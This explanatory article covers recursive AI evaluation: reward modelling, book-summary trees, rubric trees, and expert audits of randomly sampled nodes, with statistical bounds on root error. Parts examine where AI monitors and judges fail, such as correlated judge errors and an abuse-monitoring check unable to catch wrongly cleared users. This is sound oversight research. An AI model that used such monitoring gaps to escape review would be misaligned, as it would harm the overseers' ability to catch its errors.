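# Anchoring Recursive AI Evaluation with Expert Audits of Randomly Sampled Subtasks

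## What is recursive evaluation, and what does an expert audit add?

Recursive evaluation is a method for judging work that is too long or too technical for one person to judge as a whole. The evaluator splits the question of whether the work is good into smaller questions, splits those again if they are still too big, and combines the answers into a single verdict. In the version AI researchers study, AI systems answer most of the questions. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose output they cannot readily check. An expert audit adds a person from outside the process, who judges a random sample of the small questions without help. How much those few judgements can establish about the final verdict depends partly on statistics and partly on how errors in the smaller answers affect that verdict.

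### Reward modelling, and what makes it recursive

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by scoring its behaviour with a number called the reward. For most useful tasks, nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed learning it from people. A person gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, for instance by picking the better of two attempts. A second model, the reward model, learns from that feedback, and the agent trains on the reward model's scores while the person continues to give feedback. The person doesn't have to score every action or know how to do the task, as long as they can recognise a good result. The approach therefore assumes, as Leike and colleagues state explicitly, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it.

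Evaluating a result may be easier than producing it but still too hard for a person. Leike and colleagues give the examples of machine code, a large corporate network, and a new gene in an ecosystem, whose effects may take years to show. For such cases they propose recursive reward modelling. Agent 1 trains on a person's unaided feedback. After that, agent k − 1 helps the person evaluate what agent k produces, and this assisted feedback trains agent k. The help might be a summary of a large amount of material, relevant background, or the answer to a sub-problem that the person has separated out.

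Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To give it a single reward, a person would have to read and assess an entire novel. So assistant agents extract the plot, check the spelling and grammar, summarise how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose, and the person uses their reports to judge the novel. Each assistant has a narrower job than the novelist and was itself trained through reward modelling. Only the evaluation is divided up, and the novelist agent still writes the whole novel. The assistants must together cover everything that matters, because the novelist agent has no incentive to do well on an aspect that none of them assesses.

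### A book as a tree

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a working system of this kind, built at OpenAI. A fixed algorithm cuts a book into passages of around 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a version of the language model GPT-3 summarises each passage. The system then joins 10 to 13 of those summaries, has the same model summarise the result, and repeats the process until one summary covers the book. Human labellers wrote example summaries for individual steps and compared pairs of the model's attempts, which supplied the data for a reward model. A labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a full book and another hour to summarise it, in total over fifty times as long as a single step took.

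Wu and colleagues' system does not quite fit recursive reward modelling, because its tree divides the work of summarising as well as judging. They count it as a form of recursive reward modelling because they see the lower summaries as a way to help a person evaluate the higher ones.

The system gives a convenient vocabulary. Each summarising task is a *node* of a tree. A *leaf* is a node that nobody splits further, so it works on the text of the book itself; the *root* is the node at the top. A node's *height* is its longest distance from a leaf below it. Leaves have height 0, and nodes of equal height form a *level*. An average book gives about 200 leaves and 20 nodes of height 1, and the tree usually reaches height 3. Above height 1 the system joins up to eight summaries at a time, so 20 of them make three groups. That yields a rounded tree of 224 nodes that will do for worked examples:

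| Height | Nodes | What each node works from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaves) | 200 | a passage of the book |
| 1 | 20 | ten leaf summaries |
| 2 | 3 | six or seven summaries from height 1 |
| 3 (root) | 1 | three summaries from height 2 |

Suppose the book is the AI-written fantasy novel, and an editor wants to know whether its plot is coherent. Each node's answer is its summary. The editor judges the plot from the root's answer, which summarizes the whole book, so that answer stands in for the top-level verdict.

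An editor who reads only the root's work has looked at one node in 224, less than half a percent of the evaluation. For a book ten times as long, the share would be about one in 2,200. Leike and colleagues anticipated that as k grows, the person would do a smaller part of the evaluating and rely more on the other agents. They left open whether errors accumulate on the way up. Small mistakes by agent k − 1 might cause larger ones in agent k, or the process might correct itself if several agents check one another or train specifically to look for mistakes. Leike and colleagues suggest that if somebody could bound the accumulation, one could argue step by step that the whole hierarchy is sound, as in a proof by induction.

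The evidence from Wu and colleagues leans towards errors accumulating. Labellers scored whole-book summaries well below the summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors adding up from level to level. But the two groups of labellers applied different standards, because those who scored whole-book summaries had read the book, while those who scored a step saw only that step's input. An example from *Pride and Prejudice* shows the mechanism more clearly. In one passage a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the surrounding chapter makes plain that he wants a dance. The leaf model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Every node above that leaf works from this report rather than from the chapter.

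Models are much stronger now than in 2021, but the risk remains. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) also warns that mistakes in subtasks can spread and corrupt the final answer as the recursion deepens. It notes that a finished subtask passes on its answer but discards its working, so an error in the working need not affect neighbouring subtasks. This protection is only partial, because a wrong answer is still passed on.

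### Trees in use

Recursive evaluation is now used well beyond book summaries. Much of it uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria against which an AI judge scores an open-ended answer. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) refines such lists recursively. A language model proposes criteria after seeing the task and eight sample answers. If more than two of the samples satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into finer ones, because it is too coarse to distinguish good answers from bad. Filters then remove criteria that repeat others or that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. The loop stops once the filters have rejected more than fifteen proposals, and a weighting step keeps closely related criteria from counting twice.

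On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult pairs of answers, the average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to about 20. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge rose from 55.6% with no rubric to 73.3% with the expanded rubrics, but fell to 42.9% with rubrics that a model wrote in one pass from the task alone. Splitting a judgement can therefore greatly improve or reduce accuracy, depending on who splits it and how. The procedure has no step in which a person reviews the criteria, and even the filter's standard for the right direction comes from comparing two models. Shen and colleagues also use the finished rubrics as a training reward, so the next model learns any faults in them.

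Shen and colleagues combine their refined criteria in a flat weighted sum, while *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tree structure. *QUEST* trains agents that search the web and write up what they find. A language model invents each training task together with a rubric tree. For tasks with checkable answers, a model-written program marks every leaf as pass or fail, the inner nodes combine the marks, and the score at the root is the reward. Other systems combine marks differently. In *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a web browser, a failed child node passes a zero up the tree if the rubric marks it as critical; other children contribute to an average. *RubricsTree* (2026) applies a tree of medical criteria to AI health assistants; the stated reason is that doctors cannot annotate at the volume required.

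Monitoring uses the same recursive structure. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic watches for abuse of a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. Claude summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, then combines hundreds of those summaries into a report, usually on one user, and indicates whether a person should take a look.

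Adoption of the method doesn't prove that it is sound. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, notes that recursive reward modelling delegates parts of the judgement to learned evaluators, and says it is too early to rank the approach against other ways of overseeing agents in production.

### Why the expert works without help

In a direct expert audit, a qualified person judges a sampled node without help from the AI evaluators being examined. The expert may consult the book, look things up and take as long as needed. Whether the expert should judge the node against the summaries it received or against the book is a separate and important question.

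The ban on help may look perverse, since recursive reward modelling exists because unaided people cannot evaluate the whole. But they can often evaluate a part. Wu and colleagues put the reading time for a leaf passage at two and a half minutes. (Some nodes higher up may defeat an unaided expert, which is a problem of its own.)

The ban exists because help changes the measurement. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 annotators tag quotations from community conversations with themes. Some worked alone and others saw a model's suggested tags. On the main set of 200 quotations, 40% of the tags chosen by a majority of the unaided annotators matched GPT-4's suggestions. Among annotators who had seen the suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%. Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against both sets of human tags using the F1 score, which penalises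 both missed and spurious tags and is 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided tags and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Its own tags were the same both times, so the difference came from the human tags. The annotators were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and Schroeder and colleagues allow that specialists might be less swayed by suggestions. Still, an audit that inflated the evaluators' marks by even a fraction of that amount would be worse than no audit, because it would look like confirmation that the evaluators were accurate.

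An expert auditing a node must eventually see its answer to assess it, but can record an independent judgement first and then compare the two. The tagging experiment separated judgement from comparison more fully, because the unaided annotators never saw the model's tags and the researchers made the comparison.

An expert auditor's errors are less likely than a different AI system's to fall on the same nodes as the AI evaluator's errors. The AI auditor would be cheaper and would make fewer mistakes on many tasks, but AI systems tend to share mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which leaves the ten with about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. (The usual formula for correlated measurements gives the same figure: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.) The dependence was stronger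 among the most accurate judges, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar trend, with models' errors growing more alike as the models grow more capable.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more basic limit. It uses "anchor" for the point at which reference information enters a system from outside. It shows that if two situations leave identical records but call for different verdicts, no monitor that reads only the record can get both right, and adding more monitors of the same record doesn't help. Ten AI judges who read only "he asks for her hand in marriage" are in that position until someone checks the novel. A machine with access to the text could do this, so the argument shows that outside information is needed, but not that a human must supply it. The case for a person here rests on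 the shared errors.

### Why chance picks the nodes

Suppose the expert has time for 40 of the 224 nodes (an invented figure). Choosing the 40 about which the AI evaluators report the least confidence is a reasonable way to look for errors but a poor way to estimate how many there are, because a sample tilted towards low confidence can underrepresent the errors a model makes confidently, as Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. In a random sample, each node has a known probability of selection. The probabilities may differ between nodes if the analysis corrects for it, but none may be zero. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, set a minimum audit probability, which keeps their estimates valid even when the AI judges are biased.

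Anthropic's checks show how easily an audit can miss one kind of error. Staff compared a varied set of interaction summaries with the originals and found 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. For the reports one level up, they read the cited prompts and a random sample of others, but only when a reviewer agreed that the report pointed to a possible violation. This check tests whether alarms are justified, but it cannot catch a report that wrongly cleared a user.

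Now suppose the expert finds all 40 nodes correct. From those judgements alone, accuracy could be anywhere from 18% to 100%, because the other 184 nodes could all be wrong. Choi and colleagues draw this distinction between what the labels establish and what the sampling method adds. If 15 or more of the 224 nodes were wrong, the chance that a random sample of 40 would miss all of them is less than 5%. The expert can therefore state that at most 14 nodes, about 6%, are wrong, using a method that gives a false bound at most one time in twenty. This statement is called a *confidence bound*, and it assumes that the expert recognises errors in the nodes they check.

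Xie and colleagues did something close to this on their own training data. Ten annotators inspected 100 randomly drawn tasks with checkable answers, some of which had more than 100 rubric nodes and took over an hour each. They found a faulty rubric tree in one task and no wrong final answers. By the same reasoning, the 95% upper bounds are just under 5% for faulty trees and 3% for wrong answers, which is good but less reassuring than pass rates of 99% and 100% suggest. They audited whole tasks. Auditing single nodes takes far less work per check, but the bound then applies to the share of faulty nodes, and nodes are not equally important. The errors in fourteen faulty leaves may disappear in the summaries above them, while one bad summary at height 2 feeds directly into the root.

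## Does the expert check one step or everything beneath it?

Suppose the expert has drawn a node at height 1, which consists of ten leaf summaries and the paragraph a model wrote to combine them. The expert could compare the paragraph with the ten summaries, or directly with the ten passages of the novel that they summarize. The same paragraph can pass one comparison and fail the other.

In a *step audit*, the expert assumes that the answers a node received are correct and checks only the node's own work. In a *subtree audit*, the expert checks the node's answer against the original material, which also checks everything beneath the node.

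In an invented example, a height-1 model combines summaries of ten passages from a novel. In the seventh passage a prisoner escapes because a guard falls asleep, but the model that summarised it wrote that the guard took a bribe. The other nine summaries are accurate. The height-1 model combines all ten faithfully, so its paragraph repeats the bribe. The paragraph passes a step audit because it adds nothing to the ten summaries and leaves out nothing important, but it fails a subtree audit because no guard in the novel takes a bribe.

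The leaf contains a *step error*, a fault in what one node does (splitting, judging or combining), judged as if the answers it received were correct. The height-1 paragraph contains an *answer error*, which means it is wrong compared with the truth, whatever the cause. Because the cause is a wrong answer from below, it is also an *inherited error*. If the bribe survives to the root, the tree of 224 nodes has one step error and four answer errors, at the leaf, height 1, height 2 and the root. A reported error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of audit produced it.

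A step can also be wrong even though its answer is true. Suppose the height-1 model had ignored its input and written that the guard fell asleep. This is true in the novel, but nothing in the ten summaries supports it. The labellers who worked for Wu and colleagues saw something similar. In a summary of a Star Wars passage, the model used the fact that Leia is Anakin Skywalker's daughter, which the passage did not mention. When summarizing a prequel to the Hunger Games books, it also brought in characters from the main trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. A step audit counts both as faults, which seems right, because adding details that aren't in the input is unreliable even when the details are true.

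### Why single steps might be enough

A subtree audit checks everything beneath a node, so it requires more reading at greater heights, from about 25 minutes at height 1 to the whole book at the root. A step audit checks only one step and stays small at every height, since even the root's input is only three summaries. If step audits were enough, an expert could check any node without reading the novel.

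The argument that they are enough is an induction of the kind Leike and colleagues had in mind. It has two premises:

- every leaf's answer is right;
- every step above the leaves is sound, meaning that if the answers going in are right, the answer coming out is right.

A height-1 node receives only leaf answers. Those are right and the node's step is sound, so its answer is right. This holds for all 20 nodes at height 1, and the same reasoning then applies to the three nodes at height 2 and finally to the root.

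The argument is more useful to an auditor in reverse. If the root's answer is wrong, either the root's own step is faulty or one of the three answers it received is wrong. The same reasoning applies to the node that gave the wrong answer, so following wrong answers down the tree leads to a faulty step or a wrong leaf in at most three moves. So if the premises cover everything that can go wrong, a wrong root answer means that at least one node would fail a step audit, and an expert who step-audited all 224 nodes would find it.

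Wu and colleagues also gave the model earlier summaries from the same depth of the tree as context, so an error can spread to other summaries at that depth as well as up the tree. The induction still works if it follows the order in which the model wrote the summaries, since each summary depends only on earlier ones.

### Where the premises give way

The induction assumes that the model asked the right subquestions. In the novelist agent example, the assistants report on plot, spelling, characters and prose. If the novel copies its best scenes from another writer, all four reports can be right and the agent can combine them faithfully, but the verdict "a good novel" is still wrong because nobody asked about copying. Splitting the question is part of the parent node's work, so this omission is by definition the parent's step error. An expert who only compares the answer with the reports will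 not notice it. The expert has to write down what would settle the parent's question before looking at how the model split it.

The book tree avoids the crudest version of this problem because a fixed algorithm splits the text and every passage reaches some leaf. Wu and colleagues point out that a model could learn to do the splitting instead, in which case the split would also need auditing. They also leave open how far natural tasks can be split.

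The premise that every leaf is right is useful only if an expert can tell whether a leaf is right. In the *Pride and Prejudice* example, an expert who sees only the passage the model saw might well also mistake the invitation to dance for a marriage proposal and approve the summary. Both audits of a leaf use the text of the book, but they can disagree here if only one lets the expert read beyond that passage. In a subtree audit, the expert should be free to read as much of the surrounding book as the judgement needs.

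Supplying the earlier summaries helps with context from before a passage but not after it. Wu and colleagues mention mystery novels as a hard case, because a detail in an early chapter can matter only near the end.

A checker can also easily get more context than intended. Labellers who worked through a book's first leaf tasks in order knew more about the story than the model did. Wu and colleagues list this among their mistakes, because the labellers and the model were no longer doing the same task. An expert who happens to draw several neighbouring nodes would likewise no longer be judging the later ones from their input alone.

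The most serious gap concerns patterns that aren't visible in any single node. Wu and colleagues describe small signs of growing love or resentment that are each too minor for a chapter summary but together make up a major theme of the book. Each leaf model correctly omits its own small sign, and the models above combine what they receive. The root summary therefore lacks the theme even though no step contains an error.

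This is nearly the whole problem for an editor who wants to know whether the plot is coherent. Suppose the hero's sword sinks in chapter 3 and is back in the hero's hand in chapter 30. If both leaf models omit the sword as a trivial detail, no node receives both facts. In the rounded tree, two passages picked at random share a height-1 node less than 5% of the time. About two thirds of the time, the only node above both is the root, which works from three short summaries. Subtree audits below the root don't fully solve this, because even at height 2 the expert reads only about a third of the novel.

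The induction holds if we redefine "right" so that a leaf summary without the sword counts as wrong because the root needed the sword. But a right leaf answer must then contain everything the top-level question will turn out to need, and no expert can judge that from one passage. The models have to discard nearly everything, because they reduce about 120,000 tokens of novel to at most 384 tokens at the root.

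The reply is stronger if every node is given the top-level question. Wu and colleagues tried this in a small test with 100 questions about books and film scripts. They judged that ordinary summaries allowed a correct answer to 10 of the questions, and that inserting the question at every step of the tree raised the number to 29. Most questions still could not be answered correctly (some were paired with the wrong book), and the model had to run the whole tree again for each question. For the editor, this suggests telling every leaf model to record who holds what, rather than asking for a general summary that might leave out the sword.

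### A system trained on step verdicts

Wu and colleagues told labellers to judge each summary only against its direct input, not against the full passage of the book it covered. The model was therefore trained on judgments of individual steps.

They would have preferred the other standard, under which the labeller judges a summary of that stretch of the book, using the lower summaries as an aid and going back to the text when necessary. They thought this might have reduced the build-up of errors, because a labeller facing contradictory or confusing summaries could have checked the source. They did not use it because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, the software would have become more complicated, and the labellers' task would have been harder. Current models can take in a whole novel, so the length limit no longer applies, but this standard would still mean more work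 for people.

Under the direct-input standard, a model is not penalized for faithfully repeating a falsehood from its input. This fits the low scores that readers gave the whole-book summaries, although nobody trained a second system under the other standard for comparison. There is more direct evidence from the labellers, who agreed with one another less when they judged the input summaries to be less coherent. So step verdicts are least dependable where errors have accumulated in the inputs. An expert cannot take ten summaries as correct if two of them contradict each other, so the audit instructions should cover that case.

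### Evidence from checking AI reasoning

Most research on step-by-step checking uses mathematics and physics problems, where a model writes its solution as numbered steps. Such a solution is like a very thin tree, because each step uses some earlier results and adds one more.

Research on checking individual steps began with training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on each step, known as process supervision, with feedback on the final outcome in 2022. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues established the modern process reward model, which scores steps, using a dataset called PRM800K. Training results have since been mixed, and Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Hard2Verify* that step scores used as rewards have brought only limited gains over outcome scores. Much of the newer work instead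 measures whether a checker can find the first wrong step.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a wrong step. Pandit and colleagues had experts mark a step as incorrect if it contains a mistake or follows from an earlier one. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) instructs its AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, not to count valid reasoning from an earlier wrong result as an error. The first rule corresponds to auditing everything beneath a step, and the second to auditing the step alone. If a twelve-step solution's only mistake is at step 3 and every later step depends on it, ten steps are wrong under the first rule and one under the second.

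*LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning, avoids the dispute because its task is to find only the earliest error. No previous step is wrong, so the verdict on the step matches the verdict on its answer.

Finding the earliest error is hard, even for people who know the subject. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators checked 18 AI solutions to difficult physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives similar figures for two expert annotators of mathematical work. They agreed 89% of the time on whether to accept or reject a solution and, when both rejected it, 53% of the time on the step.

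AI checkers show the same gap. On olympiad-style problems, GPT-5 scored 90 out of 100 at judging whole solutions and 70 at naming the first error, according to Pandit and colleagues. Part of the difference is unavoidable, since naming the step is a stricter test. GPT-5 is an old model by now, but the newer physics study doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away. Eight AI monitors, some of them weak models, worked without the correct answer and named the exact step in 26% of faulty solutions on average. The strongest, Fable 5, flagged 73% of the faulty solutions and raised a false alarm on about 4% of the sound ones.

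An expert who audits a sampled node has an easier job than these checkers, because the step is picked at random and the expert does not have to search for it. However, Yeadon and colleagues found that two adjacent steps were often both defensible as the first error. If two experts would place the same fault at neighbouring nodes, whether a sampled node counts as faulty depends on which expert audits it. Subtree verdicts may vary less between experts, since they are closer to judging whether anything is wrong at all, but these studies did not test that on evaluation trees.

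Error detection also depends on what the checker is shown. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, separate "native" errors from "accumulation" errors, which correspond closely to step errors and inherited errors. When GPT-4o was given the whole solution so far, it recognised 13% of the accumulation errors in a set of wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers then had it judge each step against only the earlier steps it relied on, and used the links between steps to mark everything that rested on a faulty one. Detection of accumulation errors rose to 45%, and of native errors from 48% to 55%. The models date from 2024, and another model supplied most of the reference labels, but the result favours narrow step audits, with inherited errors identified from the structure of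 the tree rather than by the checker's judgement.

Wang and colleagues show that a mistake can look plausible given everything before it and become visible only in what follows, so their method also checks whether each step properly supports the next. On arithmetic puzzles of increasing size, a checker that looked only at earlier steps scored 99% on the smallest and 47% on the largest. Their method scored 57% on the largest, so looking ahead helped, but long chains remained hard. An expert auditing a leaf could similarly look at how the node above used the leaf's summary.

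Many step errors do not affect the answer. Of 107 faulty solutions in the physics study, 24 reached the correct answer, and only two of those had a fault in the argument for it. In the other 22, the model repaired the mistake, abandoned that line of reasoning, made a false side remark, or made a calculation error that did not affect the conclusion. An expert who counts every step error equally will therefore make the evaluators look worse than their answers warrant. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has annotators distinguish fatal errors from recoverable ones, and an audit form could easily do the same.

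### Recording both verdicts

Step audits suit an editor who wants to know how well the evaluators do their own jobs, for instance to decide what to retrain, because each failure is attributed to the node where the expert finds it. Subtree audits suit an editor who wants to know whether to believe a particular answer, wherever an error might have entered. Step verdicts support a conclusion about the root only through the induction, whose premises have gaps. A subtree verdict on the root needs no induction, but the expert has to read the whole novel, which is the work the tree was meant to save.

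When the expert does both audits on the same node, the pair of verdicts carries more information than either alone:

| Step audit | Subtree audit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | sound work and a true answer |
| pass | fail | a wrong answer from below, or missing context |
| fail | fail | a fault at this node, perhaps with others beneath it |
| fail | pass | a harmless or lucky fault |

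The expert should audit the step first and write down the verdict before opening the novel. An expert who already knows that the guard fell asleep will struggle to treat the bribe as correct. Knowing that an answer is true can also make a checker too forgiving. Yeadon and colleagues told AI monitors the correct answer after they had given a first verdict. When a solution had the right answer but a faulty step, the monitors withdrew justified warnings 19 percentage points more often than when they were only asked to look again. The result comes from AI checkers and only 24 solutions, but people in the tagging experiment were easily swayed too.

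Subtree audits take longer, so the expert might do a step audit on every sampled node and a subtree audit on a random share of them. Over many nodes, the pairs of verdicts can help show which level has gone wrong. The node with the sleeping guard would pass a step audit, so that audit alone would not alert the editor to a problem. A subtree audit alone would make the editor suspect the height-1 model, which did its job properly. With both verdicts, the editor would know to check the ten leaves.

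## How does an error rate among nodes bound the error at the top?

Suppose the expert has step-audited nodes from many books and can put an upper bound on the share of faulty steps. The editor wants to know the share of books whose root summary is wrong. A short probability argument uses the first share to bound the second, but the simplest version is useful only if almost all the steps are correct.

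### Adding up the chances

If the induction holds, a wrong root means that the tree contains at least one step error (a wrong leaf counts as one). So wrong roots cannot be more common than trees with a step error. The share of trees with a step error, in turn, cannot exceed the average number of step errors per tree, because each such tree adds at least one to the total. With N nodes and a mean step error rate of ε, that average is N × ε:

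chance of a wrong root ≤ chance of at least one step error ≤ N × ε

This is the union bound. If one node in 10,000 is faulty, a tree of 224 nodes has a wrong root at most 2.24% of the time.

The bound holds even if the errors aren't independent, which matters because a model that misreads one chapter of a book probably misreads others. Suppose 100 books contain ten step errors between them. Up to ten roots are wrong if the errors fall in ten different books, but at most one is wrong if they all fall in the same book. Clustering therefore only makes the bound looser.

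Assuming that errors are independent would tighten the bound only slightly. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and calculated the chance of a perfect solution by multiplying the success rates of the steps. At a step error rate of 0.1%, this method gives a 20.1% chance of at least one error in 224 steps, against 22.4% from the union bound. The bound is pessimistic mostly because it assumes that any step error makes the root wrong. That assumption is accurate for a puzzle that allows no wrong moves, but often too strict for a summary.

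The bound is too optimistic in one respect, because the induction behind it has gaps. The root can be wrong even when every step is sound, as with the hero's reappearing sword. The complete bound is therefore N × ε plus the chance of this happening. Step audits cannot measure that chance, however many the expert does. If it is 3%, an editor who tolerates 5% wrong roots can allow only 2% for step errors.

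### What the example tree demands

If the second term is zero and the editor tolerates 5% wrong roots, each of the 224 nodes can have a step error rate of 5% / 224, or about 0.022%. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, the expert needs about 13,400 randomly drawn step audits with no failures (roughly, n clean audits give an upper limit of 3/n). If the expert instead does subtree audits of roots, the 5% limit applies directly, and 59 clean audits are enough.

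An expert who samples random nodes checks about as many as there are in 60 whole book trees, which contain 13,440 nodes. The number is this large because the bound has to cover the worst case, in which each bad tree contains exactly one bad node. Auditing the root detects such a tree for certain, while auditing one of its nodes at random has a 1 in 224 chance of detecting it. Sampling nodes therefore takes many more audits than sampling roots, but each root audit takes far longer, so the gap in hours is much smaller than the gap in counts.

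The expert can also audit answers at an intermediate height, since a wrong root answer requires either a wrong answer at that height or a faulty step above it. Subtree audits of the three height-2 answers, plus a step audit of the root, cover the whole tree with four kinds of check instead of 224. The figures in each row of the table hold if the expert draws at random from all the checks in that row and finds no failures.

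| Answers checked against the book | Steps checked above them | Tolerable failure rate | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the root) | 0 | 5% | 59 |
| 3 at height 2 | 1 | 1.25% | about 240 |
| 20 at height 1 | 4 | 0.21% | about 1,440 |
| 200 leaves | 24 | 0.022% | about 13,400 |

Confirming a low error rate also requires very accurate experts. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of long web-search tasks, scores answers with rubric trees that average 50 nodes and have as many as 603. A human evaluator independently judged 720 leaves and disagreed with the AI judge on 35. A review found that the human was wrong on 27 of the 35. At that rate, nearly 4%, an expert doing 13,400 audits would raise about 500 false alarms, and someone would have to resolve all of them before declaring the sample error-free.

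The AI judge was at fault in seven cases, or about 1%. Reviewers looked only at disagreements, so that figure omits any errors that the judge and the human shared. Even so, it is more than forty times the rate the editor needs, and these leaves are simple checks, such as whether a web page supports a statement.

Sampling nodes is useful when nobody can audit the root. An editor can read a novel in a dozen hours, but no expert can review an entire large corporate network, one of the examples from Leike and colleagues. The only option may then be to audit individual steps, either throughout the tree or only above the largest subtrees that an expert can manage.

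However, auditing nodes doesn't remove the need for enough trees. An expert who checked every step of ten trees and found no errors would know that those ten roots were right, if the induction holds. The expert could conclude only that at most 26% of further trees from the same source have wrong roots.

### Verdicts that average

The union bound assumes that every node can overturn the verdict, which is much too pessimistic for a tree of scores whose root is an average. In such a tree, the important quantity is a node's *influence weight*, which is how much its error can change the verdict at the root.

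In *RubricsTree*, the root has weight 1 and every node divides its weight equally among its children, so a leaf's weight is the product of 1/(number of children) for every node above it. If the book tree were a rubric of this kind, a leaf under a height-2 node with seven children would weigh 1/3 × 1/7 × 1/10, or 1/210, and a leaf under the height-2 node with six children would weigh 1/180. The weights of all 200 leaves add up to 1.

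Suppose an AI judge marks each leaf 0 or 1. Correcting one wrong mark moves the root's score by that leaf's weight. Correcting all the wrong marks, one after another, moves the score by at most the sum of their weights. Averaged over many trees, this gives:

expected error in the root's score ≤ w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₂₀₀ε₂₀₀

Here w is a leaf's weight and ε is its error rate. Since the weights add up to 1, the right-hand side is a weighted mean of the error rates, so the bound doesn't grow with the number of leaves. If 1% of marks are wrong, the score is off by at most 0.01 on average, whether the tree has 200 leaves or 20,000.

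An expert can sample in proportion to these weights without calculating them. The expert starts at the root and picks a random child at each step until reaching a leaf. The share of wrong marks among leaves reached this way estimates the weighted error rate.

An editor who needs a pass or a fail can use the same bound, provided that the book's true score isn't too close to the pass mark. If the score is at least 0.2 from the mark, only a total error of 0.2 or more can change the verdict. An error that averages 0.01 can be that large at most 5% of the time. So an error rate of 1% is low enough, where the union bound required 0.022%, and the editor needs about 300 clean audits instead of 13,400.

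A small audit in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much averaging can help. People checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts on single criteria, six for each of 100 responses, and agreed with 90.9% of them (weighted by importance). The responses were then compared in 50 pairs, so each comparison depended on 12 verdicts. If disagreements were independent, about two thirds of the pairs would contain at least one. Yet the people and GPT-4o preferred the same response in 48 of the 50 pairs (96%). With so few pairs, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 12%, but the union bound for 12 verdicts would have been over 100% and therefore useless.

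Weights also work for nodes in the middle of a tree, as long as each node has a known limit on how much it can change the root's output, whatever the other nodes answer. Free-text summaries have no obvious limit, because one false sentence about who killed the king can change the whole plot. Among the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues checked, 83 of 107 faulty ones ended in a wrong answer, which gives a rough idea of how often errors in free text reach the final answer. If step errors in the book tree reached the root as often, the tolerable error rate would rise only from 0.022% to 0.029%.

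### When one flaw is enough

Many verdicts should not be averages. Like *CAP*, *Mind2Web 2* gives a parent node zero if any critical child fails, and averages only the non-critical children. One of the benchmark's tasks asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. Each piece earns partial credit separately, but a wardrobe counts only if it meets all of its own criteria. A judge who wrongly fails the wardrobe on one criterion therefore removes a fifth of the credit for furniture. If the budget check sits directly below the root, wrongly failing it removes the whole score. Some rubrics also put criteria in sequence, so wrongly failing an early one removes the credit for all the later ones too.

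The weights depend on the metric. *Mind2Web 2* reports both the average score and the success rate, which is the share of tasks with a perfect root score. For the success rate, one wrongly failed leaf is enough to spoil a perfect answer, so every leaf has a weight of 1 and the union bound applies again. An average tree has 34 leaves, and at the measured error rate the expected number of wrongly marked leaves is about 0.33, so up to a third of the success verdicts could be wrong. For the largest tree, with 357 leaves, the bound exceeds 100%.

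A designer can make the rule less strict. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit PowerPoint slides, starts from the same rule but changes the formula so that answers earn more proportional credit. One mistaken check then lowers the score less, but so does one real and serious flaw. Averaging protects a verdict from the evaluators' errors only by making it less sensitive to each thing they evaluate, which doesn't help with a question like the editor's, where the answer depends on a single fact. If a judge marked each of 200 passages for coherence and averaged the marks, the reappearing sword would lower the novel's score by half a percentage point at most.

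### Judging each node several times

When the weights have to stay high, the error rate at each node has to come down. Meyerson and colleagues showed how well repetition can achieve this. Their system asks a model for the same step again and again until one answer is k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p and the wrong votes all favour the same alternative, the chance of ending with the right answer is:

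pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If a single run errs 1% of the time, requiring a lead of two votes lowers each node's error rate to about 0.01% and takes roughly two runs per node. The union bound on the chance of any error in the tree of 224 nodes is then 2.3%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three to solve a puzzle of more than a million steps without an error.

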